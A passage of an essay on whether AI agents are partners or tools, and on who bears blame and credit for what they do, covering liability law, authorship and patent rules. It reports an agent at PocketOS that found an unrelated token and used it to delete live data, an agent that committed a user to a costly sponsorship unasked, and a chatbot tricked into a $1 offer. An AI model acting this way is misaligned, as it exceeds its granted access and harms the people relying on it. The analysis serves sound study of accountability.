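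This result needs some caution because the group probably included only about 60 managers for each label, and the companies had decided for themselves whether to put AI on their charts. Managers at such companies may differ from others in ways that affect how they respond to the label. Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI reproduced the pattern. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a summary from a research group on the digital economy, reports that treating the agents as employees did not increase adoption of AI either.

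### What feelings can settle

A feeling of partnership is poor evidence that a machine is a partner. A cursor that only appears to read can strengthen the feeling, and describing a partner differently can change how people regard it even when its behaviour stays the same. Followers in human pairs often felt that they weren't pressing the button, but this is weak evidence that they and their partners hadn't pressed it together.

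However, what people feel and believe can affect what they intend, and the human's intention is one of Bratman's conditions. An employee who thinks of the coding agent as a teammate may start to plan the work as a joint activity, tell the agent what they will do themselves and wait for its reply. The label has then helped to meet Bratman's condition on the human side. But it doesn't give the agent the matching intention, so it could complete a partnership only if the agent already had that intention.

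The experiments bear more directly on the charge that the word misleads. If today's machines have no conscious experience, "teammate" made the students' beliefs less accurate, though only modestly if their ratings resembled those in the earlier experiment. The people who felt watched by the writing editor do not seem to have been misled in the same way, since they knew it was software and mostly kept calling it a tool. The managers' case is more worrying because the label made some of them worse at checking documents, at least where their companies had put AI on the chart. Giving an AI agent a job title at work may therefore do more harm than calling it a co-worker in an advertisement.

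None of this tests the worry that employees will expect loyalty and discretion from an AI "co-worker" whose records their manager can read. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of staff the same agent, calling it a co-worker in one group and a tool in the other, and comparing how freely each group complains to it about their manager.

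## Who is to blame when a machine does harm

Some managers felt less accountable for the errors in a document when they believed an AI "employee" had written it. That feeling does not make them less responsible. The case of the coding agent that sped up the billing program and deleted customer records is useful for working out who is responsible when a machine does harm.

On none of the main views is the agent itself to blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues explain why with four levels of responsibility, which they take from the philosopher David Shoemaker:

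- **Causal responsibility:** a driver has a seizure and crashes into a bank, which gives somebody the chance to rob it.
- **Attributability:** a child means to help with a robbery but thinks it is a game.
- **Answerability:** the child can explain that they robbed the bank for the money, but doesn't see what is wrong with it.
- **Accountability:** the adult who planned the robbery also understands why it is wrong.

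The agent that erased PocketOS's database wrote afterwards that it had guessed when it should have checked. If we take this at face value, the agent was answerable, since it could give its reasons. To be accountable, it would also have to understand why the loss mattered to the people who suffered it, and few philosophers think current systems do.

### Four verdicts on the deleted records

Under Johnson and Verdicchio's triad, both the people who handed over a goal and the people who built something to achieve it are candidates for blame. The employee asked for a faster program, and the laboratory's engineers built an agent that could delete records to deliver one. The next step is to ask what limits each of them set.

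Nyholm would begin with the employee, who started the job and was supposed to supervise it. The laboratory may also be responsible if it monitors the agent and keeps updating it, as Google did with its cars. Köhler would ask who failed to take due care in supplying or using something risky. The laboratory should have tested the agent and warned its customers, the employer should have limited what the agent could reach, and the employee should have checked the plan.

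Evans, Robbins and Bryson's view suggests a rule for assigning blame, though their abstract does not state one. If somebody always chooses a machine's ends, that person should answer for what it does in pursuing them. In an office this is often the employer, who wanted cheaper billing and chose the agent to get it. But nobody chose the deletion as an end, so the heteronomy view also needs the principle that whoever sets an end answers for the means they leave to the machine. This is plausible for a boss who tells the staff "I don't care how you do it", but less so for one who sets sensible limits that the machine gets round.

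| View | Who answers first | Ground | If everyone took due care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triad | Those who set the goal and those who built the agent | They handed over a goal without adequate limits | Unclear |
| Supervised partnership | The employee, and the laboratory if it manages the agent | They started, supervised or managed the work | Still these people |
| Instrument use | Whoever was careless | Norms for supplying and using risky things | Perhaps nobody |
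| Heteronomy | Whoever set the agent's goals, often the employer | The agent served that person's ends | Still this person |

The views agree about blame when somebody has plainly done wrong. Suppose the posted plan included the step "remove inactive customers" and the employee approved the plan without reading it. On every view, the employee is at least partly to blame. If the laboratory knew that its agent tended to delete things and didn't disclose it, there is also reason on every view to blame the laboratory.

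The accounts start to differ if the employer orders an employee to run the agent overnight and leaves them no time to check its plans. On the heteronomy view, the employer is first to blame because the agent was serving the employer's ends. On the instrument view, the employer is first to blame for using a risky thing carelessly. On Nyholm's account, the blame seems to fall on the employee as the nominal supervisor, unless supervision counts only when the person is able to carry it out.

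The views differ most on the case where everybody was careful. Köhler's verdict that the harm may be an accident is fairer to the employee, but the heteronomy view draws attention to who stood to gain, which also matters. An employer who profits from running a risk has a reason to pay for the damage even if they did nothing wrong, which supports making them liable but not blaming them.

### Nyholm's questions

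More than one person is usually a candidate, so Nyholm proposes questions for choosing among them. He asks them about cars and military robots, but they apply to other machines too:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the machine operating?
2. Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences does it follow in how it works?
4. Who is better placed to observe what it does?
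5. Who understands how it works, at least in outline?

He adds that ownership and people's roles matter too, because not every responsibility depends on direct control.

These questions are hard to answer in the case of PocketOS because four companies were involved. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. Railway, the cloud provider, deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, which also erased the backups stored on it.

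Abdelwahab gives Railway's side of the story in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens were available, but Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

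PocketOS was supervising the agent and was best placed to watch it during the task. In principle it could also have stopped the agent, but nine seconds was too little time to do so. The agent followed PocketOS's preferences about what to do, but Cursor and Anthropic had shaped how it worked and understood it best. Railway hardly appears in these answers, although its design turned a bad guess into a disaster, because the five questions are about who oversees the machine and Railway had only built what the machine acted on. But a company can be partly to blame without supervising whoever does the harm, as a bank is when burglars rob a vault that opens to any key. Nyholm can include Railway only through his remark about roles, since a company that stores other people's data has a duty to protect it.

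The questions also don't tell us how to weigh the answers. They work better as a guide to how much care we can expect from each person. Someone who can see and understand what a machine is doing should notice trouble that others would miss, and is more to blame for ignoring it. But Köhler reasons the same way about dogs and their handlers, and this reasoning doesn't require that anyone collaborated with the machine.

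### Makers and users who are not a team

De Jong's objection that a car's owner and its maker are not a team also makes Nyholm's questions harder to use, because each may have a different answer. One person can stop the car, another can update it, a third is best placed to watch it, and it drives the way a fourth prefers. If all four belonged to one organisation with a clear chain of command, we could divide responsibility among them by their positions in it, but otherwise there is no collaborative responsibility to divide. This is the case for PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, which did business with one another but had no common project.

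One response is to announce in advance that a particular party, such as the manufacturer, will answer for whatever the machine does. De Jong, drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, objects that people may think the punishment undeserved if the manufacturer could hardly have anticipated the accident. It is also hard to say who is in command when several groups with no common hierarchy have each written part of the software. If we relax the rule to be fair, we may be left with what Danaher calls a retribution gap, where people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it.

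De Jong also worries that blaming everyone a little may not add up to the amount of blame that the harm calls for. This treats blame too much like compensation, where the payments for a $10,000 loss should total $10,000. If two people who aren't working together each put a lethal dose of poison in the same well, each is fully to blame for the deaths. The worry is stronger when the lapses are small. If four companies each make a minor mistake and together they ruin a fifth, none of them has done anything bad enough to match the result.

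### Finding where the plan broke down

In *Acting with AI*, a proposal from June 2026, Yao argues that agents only imitate joint action, but that users often mistake the imitation for the real thing, so they trust the agent more and check it less. Yao proposes that Bratman's conditions for joint action could help a court find where the apparent teamwork failed, and so decide who is liable in tort, the part of the law that lets people sue for harm others have caused them.

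Yao wants courts to classify the harmful step and not the whole incident, using a log of everything the user and the agent did. They would ask four questions:

1. Did a human set a goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Was it high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected other people, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

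The answers point to an existing legal doctrine:

| What happened at the harmful step | Doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The person controlled every detail | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The agent chose the means to the person's goal | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
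| The person followed the agent's advice | Malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, or the person if they ignored warnings |
| The agent pursued a goal nobody had given it | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer |

A frolic is a serious departure from an employee's job. A courier who takes the van to visit a friend in another city is on a frolic, and the employer is not liable for a crash on the way. A short stop for coffee is only a detour, and the employer remains liable.

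One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, but he hadn't approved it, so in Bratman's terms his subplans and the agent's didn't mesh. Yao would hold liable whoever let the agent make such deals without limiting its spending or requiring it to ask for approval, unless Heyneman had knowingly given it that power.

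In another example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Yao thinks this was a failure of common knowledge. The developer may be partly liable if the system presented the invented cases as real without any warning, but the lawyers are mainly at fault if the system displayed a warning to check the citations and they did not.

In the billing example, if the agent deleted the records because a smaller database is faster to search, the deletion was an unapproved means to the employee's goal. If nothing in the log connects the deletion to the faster program, the agent had drifted from its task. In either case, the employee would probably not be liable unless they had knowingly allowed the agent to delete data. The deletion was irreversible, so the agent should have asked first.

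This result is sensible, but the borrowed doctrines support only half of it. A client is usually not liable for an independent contractor's negligence because the contractor is. Likewise, an employer is not liable for harm a courier causes on a frolic, because the courier is. Both doctrines assume a second person whom the victim can sue, and Yao denies that the agent is such a person. Yao holds the developer liable instead, on the ground that the agent's design was defective. The theory of joint action therefore helps to explain when the user is not liable, but the developer's liability must rest on product law.

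Denying that the cooperation is real also makes the diagnosis harder to state. If no AI system can have common knowledge with its user, then common knowledge was missing from every successful job too, and its absence can't explain why another job went wrong. Yao must mean that the *imitation* of cooperation broke down. That diagnosis still makes sense, because people can reasonably rely on appearances. A patient who trusts a convincing impostor has grounds for complaint even though there was never a real doctor.

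The practical proposals do not depend on the theory. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" would ask for approval before any high-risk step, show how certain it is and where its information comes from, check during long jobs that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court could hold missing records against the developer or deployer, who usually controls the logs. But nobody has tested the standard, and Yao admits that users may start clicking "approve" out of habit, without reading.

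### What the law does now

A California law, AB 316, which Yao discusses, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. A defendant in California therefore cannot rely on Sparrow's argument that a machine's autonomy relieves people of responsibility. The law does not settle how to divide liability among the developer, the employer and the employee.

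In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation is close to Köhler's ground for blame, which is carelessness with something risky. The case is simpler than PocketOS in one respect, because OpenAI built the agents, commissioned the test and ran it. De Jong's problem of makers and users who are not a team therefore hardly arises, and all four views point to OpenAI.

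Foreseeability is likely to be harder to prove. Nobody may have foreseen that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on that particular company. Yao reports a suggestion that courts ask only whether this general kind of failure was foreseeable. A developer could rarely claim to be surprised under that test, since AI companies study such failures themselves. But Yao adds that the test shows only that somebody had a duty of care, and doesn't settle how to divide the fault if several parties had one.

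Companies have also tried to disown the AI systems they deploy. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a bereavement refund, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, but a Canadian tribunal made it pay. In another case, a user tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1, but the dealership did not have to honour the offer. The airline's customer relied on the chatbot in good faith and the dealership's user did not, which explains the different outcomes whether or not either company collaborated with its chatbot.

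The European Union relies more on liability without fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems, and treats software developers as manufacturers. Someone who sells an app will be liable for a defect in the same way as someone who sells a kettle, even if they were not careless. Member states are due to apply the directive from 9 December 2026, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament.

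Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates, as long as they control the software. Nyholm similarly holds Google responsible because it continued to monitor and update its cars.

But the directive would not help the company that lost its customer records. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, it covers death, personal injury including psychological harm, damage to property for personal use, and loss of data, except data used for professional purposes. It does not cover lost money either, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains in discussing JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent makes. A hospital patient injured by a coding agent's mistake could claim against the manufacturer of the defective agent without proving that anyone was careless, but a firm that can no longer bill its customers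 has to rely on its contracts or prove negligence.

The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One is the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind one system. Lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

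### How people divide the blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two online experiments on this question with 780 people in total. Participants read about Astra, an AI system that decides how urgently hospital patients need care. Astra gave one patient too low a priority, and the patient died a preventable death. Participants then rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

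The first experiment, with 260 people, varied how much control the nurse had. In one version, Astra's decisions took effect only if the nurse approved them. In another, the nurse could step in when necessary, and in the last, nobody had control once the system was running. Ratings for the nurse were much the same in the first two versions. When the nurse had no control, they differed from both by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. For the IT staff and the board, the same differences were more than 0.73 standard deviations. Presumably people blamed the nurse less when the nurse could do nothing, and blamed the others more for setting things up that way.

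Participants therefore seem to agree with Nyholm that being able to stop a machine matters, even for someone who doesn't approve each step. This could be unfair to real operators. A nurse who is allowed to step in but has forty patients to watch is in a much worse position than one who looks at every decision, yet people may blame both equally.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met two conditions for "meaningful human control", which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed. The system must reliably respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands it. When the system failed these conditions, people blamed the IT staff and the board more. They blamed the nurse, who was closest to the death, about as much either way. The effect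 was statistically clear but small, explaining about 2 percent of the variation in blame ratings for the IT staff and 3 percent for the board.

Ratings of Astra's own responsibility barely changed in either experiment. People may have been judging only whether Astra caused the death, which it did regardless of who was watching.

### Whether a gap remains

These experiments show whom people hold responsible. Whether they also show who *is* responsible depends on a dispute that Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* traces to the philosopher Peter Strawson. Before Strawson, philosophers usually assumed that people are responsible if they had enough control and knowledge, and that it is right to hold them responsible only if they are. Strawson reversed this order, arguing that to be responsible is to be a suitable target of reactions such as resentment.

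If Strawson is right, the nurse and the board are responsible partly because of how people react to them. But the reactions must be fitting, or small children would become responsible as soon as most people blamed them. Oimann and Tollon found that all the writers they examined who believe in responsibility gaps take the older view. This makes sense, because a gap is easiest to describe if responsibility depends on control and nobody had enough of it.

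Most supposed gaps in responsibility disappear once we look for carelessness. In the PocketOS case, there are too many candidates for blame, since somebody left a powerful token in a file, somebody designed tokens that were too powerful, and somebody sold an agent that searched for one. Köhler and the philosophers Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of cases.

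However, their definition of a gap, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, also includes cases where people are to blame, but less than seems fitting, so several small lapses that add up to a disaster can still leave a gap. This also happens without machines, such as when a train crashes because a signal was dirty, a driver was tired and a timetable was too tight. AI agents may make such cases more common, because they can find and combine weaknesses that nobody had considered together.

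The clearest remaining gap in responsibility is the version of the billing example in which the employer was careful, and calling the agent a partner or an instrument does not close it. The employer can still apologise to the customers, restore what it can and pay for the rest, as a considerate dog owner would after a bite that nobody could have expected.

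## Who deserves credit for what a machine produces

The run that deleted the customer records also sped up the billing program, cutting a night's work to a few minutes. The person responsible for the lost records often doesn't deserve the credit for the faster program. Suppose the employee typed one sentence, approved the agent's plan without reading it and went home. They are partly to blame for the deletion, but they did almost nothing to earn praise for the speed.

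Giving credit can also mean saying truthfully who produced something, admiring whoever did it, or rewarding someone with money or ownership. All three are usually appropriate when one person does all the work, but when a machine does much of it, one may be appropriate without the others.

### Why credit does not mirror blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm, Danaher and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that people who use generative AI can easily earn blame but can't earn much credit. In the passage that Danaher quotes on his blog as the core thesis, they hold that recklessness or negligence is enough to make someone responsible for a bad outcome they didn't intend, while deserving credit for a good outcome takes something more, such as effort or talent. Someone who gets a language model to write an essay may supply neither, and would then deserve little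 praise even if the essay were brilliant. But they are to blame if it libels a neighbour and they never read it through.

One could object that this compares two different kinds of conduct. People deserve blame when they do worse than others could reasonably expect, and praise when they do better. A surgeon deserves blame for operating with dirty hands but no special praise for washing them, and nobody considers this asymmetry a problem. By the same standard, an employee who tests each of the agent's changes and catches a fault that most people would have missed does deserve praise for the working program.

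The objection is right that AI hasn't changed what credit and blame depend on. But if a machine does the skilled part of a job, its user has fewer chances to do better than expected and just as many chances to be careless.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation opens "achievement gaps", in which something valuable gets done but no worker has achieved it. They regard these as the positive counterpart of responsibility gaps. In their view, how great an achievement is depends on how valuable the result is, how the person's actions led to it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether they took it on voluntarily.

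The employee in the billing example does well on the first and last of these, since the faster program is valuable and, we can assume, nobody forced them to ask for it. But typing a sentence took no effort, and the idea that made the program faster came from the agent. The employee would have achieved more by working out that billing was holding up the rest of the company's work, or by writing the tests that showed the new program charged every customer correctly. Choosing the right problem and checking the answer are skills that still have value when the agent succeeds.

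The laboratory's engineers deserve credit for building an agent that can do this kind of work. They don't deserve credit for this particular reorganisation, any more than a violin maker does for a particular concert. The violinist gets the rest of the credit for the concert, but in the billing example no person had the idea, though we can truthfully say that the agent did. If admiration is fitting only for someone who can understand what was worth doing and why, part of the credit seems to belong to nobody.

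Calling the agent a partner would not fill the gap in credit. If a human colleague had thought of the reorganisation, the employee could say "we sped it up", but would owe the colleague recognition. Team members are entitled to share in a success only if they did their part.

Critics have questioned how much achievement gaps matter. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the weak claim that automation may create achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may leave people with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance.

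The billing example supports only the weak claim. An employee who no longer has to speed up old code might spend the month redesigning how the company charges its customers, which is harder and more useful. The strong claim depends on how often this happens and on whether people keep doing the harder work. The latter was easier to assume in 2020 than it is now, when an agent can often do the redesign too.

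A gap in credit also does less harm than a gap in blame, because there is no victim who is owed an answer. Still, companies pay and promote people partly for their achievements, so someone whose job is to approve an agent's work may struggle to show that they deserve a raise.

### Sarkar: the people behind the machine

So far the candidates for credit have been the user, the laboratory and the agent. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, thinks that this list leaves out the people who matter most. The argument runs as follows:

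1. To collaborate is to labour together, so anyone who speaks of human-AI collaboration should be able to say whose labour the AI's share is.
2. With ordinary software, there are two main parties. Programmers at Adobe get paid and credited for building Photoshop, and designers get paid and credited for what they make with it.
3. AI systems add a third party, the data labellers, who show the system how to do its job by marking faces in photographs, defects in products or abuse in messages.
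4. The labellers' work is not a mere input like the electricity that runs the computers. It takes judgment, and they do it for the particular system that someone is building.
5. Calling the system a collaborator gives the machine the credit for judgments that these people made.
6. "Tool" or "instrument" is therefore a more accurate and fairer word.

Sarkar connects this with a long history of hiding workers from the people who enjoy what they produce. An enslaved gardener in Louisiana, known only as Antoine, worked out how to graft pecan trees and developed a nut that people could crack by hand. A later owner of the plantation entered the nuts in an 1876 exhibition, where they won an award. In twentieth-century America, customers at an "automat" put coins in a wall of machines and took out hot meals, while cooks and dishwashers worked out of sight behind it. Sarkar sees data labelling as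 the latest case. Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling material for ChatGPT's filters, and many suffered lasting psychological harm.

The founder of an Indian labelling company defended the usual division of credit by saying that thousands of labourers built the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, but the engineer who designed it gets the credit. Sarkar replies that labelling differs from construction because labellers supply the knowledge that the system later uses, and adds that the way people share out credit for buildings may also be unfair.

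Sarkar's complaint about hidden workers is convincing, but it doesn't justify replacing "collaborator" with "tool". Sarkar describes the tool model as including only two parties, the toolmaker and the tool user, so "I made this with a tool" leaves out the labellers just as "I made this with a collaborator" does. Sarkar partly concedes this by allowing the word "collaborator" if it comes with an acknowledgement of the people whose skills the system captured. Naming the labellers and paying them properly helps them, whichever word we use for the machine.

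The argument also assumes that AI systems replay human judgments. This was always doubtful for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Sarkar discusses such systems but expects them to remain exceptions, because a computer can score its own attempts only in tightly constrained settings such as games, where it is clear who has won. Developers have since done much the same for programming and mathematics, where tests or a proof checker can mark an answer. In the billing example, none of the company's engineers had thought of the reorganisation. The agent may have pieced it together from methods in its training data, but human engineers also combine methods they have learned.

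Even so, these systems depend on people. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before they start practising on problems that a computer can mark, but the kind of contribution people make changes. A mathematics teacher contributes to a student's ability, while the mathematician whose lemma the student uses contributes to the proof. Both deserve thanks, but the proof should cite only the mathematician. If a system repeats a labeller's judgment that a message is abusive, the labeller has contributed to the product. The further a system goes beyond its examples, the more its labellers resemble the teacher. They still have a claim to decent wages and to recognition for what they taught the system, but a weaker claim to be named on everything it makes.

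### How people actually divide the credit

The best-known early case is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. A French art collective had made it with an AI system, using methods and code that came largely from other people. Ziv Epstein and colleagues used the sale as the starting point for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They found that people differed in how humanlike they thought the AI was, and that this was correlated with how they allocated credit. They then described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Those given the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologists who had developed the AI.

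This supports half of Sarkar's case, since a change of wording did move credit. But some of the credit moved from one person to another, not just from people to the machine. Calling the machine a "tool" gives more credit to the artist who uses it, but not to the people who wrote the code.

Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, tested the asymmetry more directly, with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful in one of three ways:

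- with a standard language model
- with a language model personalised on the user's own earlier work
- without AI

Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial result if the model was personalised. Whether it was personalised made no significant difference to how much they blamed users for a harmful result, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants also blamed people more when they had used either kind of model than when they had used none.

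The philosophers' account would predict roughly this. A personalised model draws on the user's earlier effort and talent, so the user deserves more praise for what it produces, but personalisation doesn't make carelessness any more excusable. By the same reasoning, an employee whose coding agent had learned from ten years of their own programs could claim more credit for the faster billing than one who used the standard agent.

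In 2025, Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz asked 155 office workers how they would credit a partner for various contributions to a piece of writing. Their paper, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, reports that people consistently gave an AI less credit than a human for an equivalent contribution. People who use AI also get less credit, according to *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), a series of experiments by Jin Kim and colleagues with more than 3,000 participants. Participants chose to pay workers less if they had used AI, even when the quality of the work was the same, because they thought these workers deserved less credit. One of the experiments involved real workers and real payments.

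If both findings hold generally, some of the credit goes to no one. The user loses it because the AI did the work, and the AI doesn't receive it because it is an AI. De Jong's worry that small shares of blame may not add up may apply to credit too. A lower payment isn't always unfair, since the worker may have spent less time. But if employers reason this way, workers have a motive to hide their use of AI.

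Art gives the clearest examples of how much a work's perceived source affects people's judgement of it. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same works as less creative, less intentional and less authentic when a label attributed them to AI. In another experiment, people were about as willing to call a robot's painting art as a human's, but much less willing to call the robot an artist.

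Dolese's paper proposes a theory, without a new experiment, that people value a work by tracing it back to a human performance. They look for signs of effort, deliberate choices, and a particular person's style. A picture made with AI may be beautiful and still lack these signs. The person who wrote the prompts may have refined them for days, but viewers tend to see that person as a curator who picked the picture rather than the artist who made it.

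Dolese describes three ways people make sense of such a picture. If they see the AI as a tool, the human remains the author, provided viewers can recognise the human's choices. If they see it as a collaborator, they think the human provides direction and judgment while the system provides variation and surprise, but the human's claim to authorship becomes fragile. If they see it as a threat, they think the machine has bypassed human creativity and may respond with anger or unease. Similarly, critics first dismissed photography as mechanical, and it gained acceptance once viewers learned to see framing and timing as the photographer's choices.

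The comparison with photography suggests that these reactions are partly habit. Visible effort is also an unreliable guide to merit, because a painter can work for a year on a dull picture, and a person may use an AI skilfully without leaving any sign of it that others recognise. The experiments are therefore good evidence of who will receive credit, but weaker evidence of who deserves it.

### Authors and inventors

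Institutions have to decide whose name goes on an article, a copyright or a patent even though these intuitions are unsettled. In practice they exclude machines from all three, but for different reasons.

Academic journals credit people rather than machines because authors have to answer for their work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. Since 2023 the committee has held that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. *Nature* adopted a similar rule in January 2023. Researchers may use AI, but they have to disclose it and answer for the result.

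This is a good reason to require a human author, but it is mostly about blame. The rule ensures that somebody has to respond if the data turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't show that this person had the ideas. When journals use "author" for both roles, they assume that whoever answers for a paper also did the intellectual work.

Under American copyright law, too, a machine cannot be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing the "Creativity Machine", a system he had built, as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author because many of its provisions make sense only for people. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life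 plus seventy years and passes to the author's family. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

One of the court's reasons bears directly on acting together. The Act defines a joint work by the authors' intention to merge their contributions into a single whole, and the court assumed that machines have no intentions. A functionalist who thinks that a coding agent has intentions would reject that reason, but the court's other reasons would still apply, because the agent has no lifespan or heirs.

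*Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not prevent people from owning what they make with AI's help, but it is harder to say how much of the work they have to do themselves. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author, though they can claim the parts they wrote, changed or arranged. It had already refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture for which Jason Allen had written at least 624 prompts, unless he disclaimed the parts that AI had generated. Allen challenged the refusal in court. His case shows that effort alone isn't enough for copyright, although Dolese's viewers look for effort when they decide who deserves credit.

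Patent law comes closest to deciding whether AI is a partner or an instrument. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to judge inventions made with AI by a test for joint inventors, under which a person must have contributed significantly. It withdrew this guidance in November 2025. The new guidance describes AI systems as instruments that human inventors use, and compares them to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. Examiners now apply the test for joint inventors only when more than one person may have contributed to an invention.

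The patent office uses Köhler's word, "instrument", for AI systems, but it relies on the legal rule that only a human can be an inventor, which an appeals court confirmed in 2022 in another case of Thaler's. Since the machine can't be a joint inventor, it has to count as something else. The argument doesn't depend on shared intentions, so an AI system that met all of Bratman's conditions would still be an instrument under this guidance.

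The user does not automatically become the inventor either, because a person must still have conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A chemist who designs a molecule and uses AI to predict its shape has done this, but the employee who only asked for a faster program has not. The patent office calls AI an instrument, but unlike a hammer, it can produce something that no person counts as having made. If the agent's reorganisation were otherwise patentable but nobody at the company had conceived it, there would be no inventor to name and so no valid patent.

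Requiring a human inventor is meant to reward human inventiveness. But applicants may lose the patent if they admit that the machine had the idea, so they have a reason to exaggerate their own part. The requirement may also encourage them to be vague about where the idea came from.

### The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

No one owns a theorem, and in November 2026 several groups had to decide how to credit an important one. In the late 2000s the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that every polynomial of a certain kind has an influential variable. Such a polynomial is like a dial wired to a row of switches, with a reading that always stays between 0 and 1. If the reading varies noticeably across the switch settings, and the wiring is not too complicated, then at least one switch must make a real difference to the reading. It follows that a quantum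 computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proves that if the polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, some variable has an influence of at least a constant times *v*^(5/2)/*d*^6. A variable's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips. David Turturean is the paper's only author and works at a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI).

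A simplified outline shows how much came from earlier mathematicians:

1. At each setting of the switches, give every switch a weight, so that flipping any group of switches changes the reading by no more than the group's total weight. Work by Agarwal and Ben-David shows that the weights never need to add up to more than a constant times *d*².
2. Pick a threshold and record only whether the reading is above it, which turns the dial into a yes-or-no function.
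3. Show that a yes-or-no function with small enough weights has an influential switch. This inequality is new, though its proof is related to a lemma that David Reimer used to prove a different conjecture.
4. Combine the results for many thresholds to get back to the original dial.

Turturean states that AI models produced the paper's mathematical statements. He chose the scope of the problem, built a "harness" (software that organises the work of many copies of a model), and ran it with an unreleased Anthropic model. Copies of the model looked for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised one another. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day. When asked to go further, they strengthened the result twice, and a proof checker accepted each version. Turturean had a copy of the model write the first draft of the paper, edited it himself, and takes responsibility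 for its correctness.

This fits the journals' rule exactly. A person who can answer for the paper is its author, and the system that produced the mathematics appears in a disclosure. The acknowledgements thank only people, including PSI's Jim Halverson, who audited the proof. Others described the same events quite differently:

| Source | Who found the proof |
|---|---|
| Turturean | AI models produced the mathematics, and Turturean answers for it |
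| PSI | PSI's research system, running an Anthropic model |
| Blanc and colleagues | Turturean, using PSI's system in combination with an Anthropic model |
| Huffstutler and colleagues | Turturean |
| Aaronson | "An AI", with congratulations to Turturean, Halverson, PSI and Claude |
| Swayne | PSI's system, using an Anthropic model |

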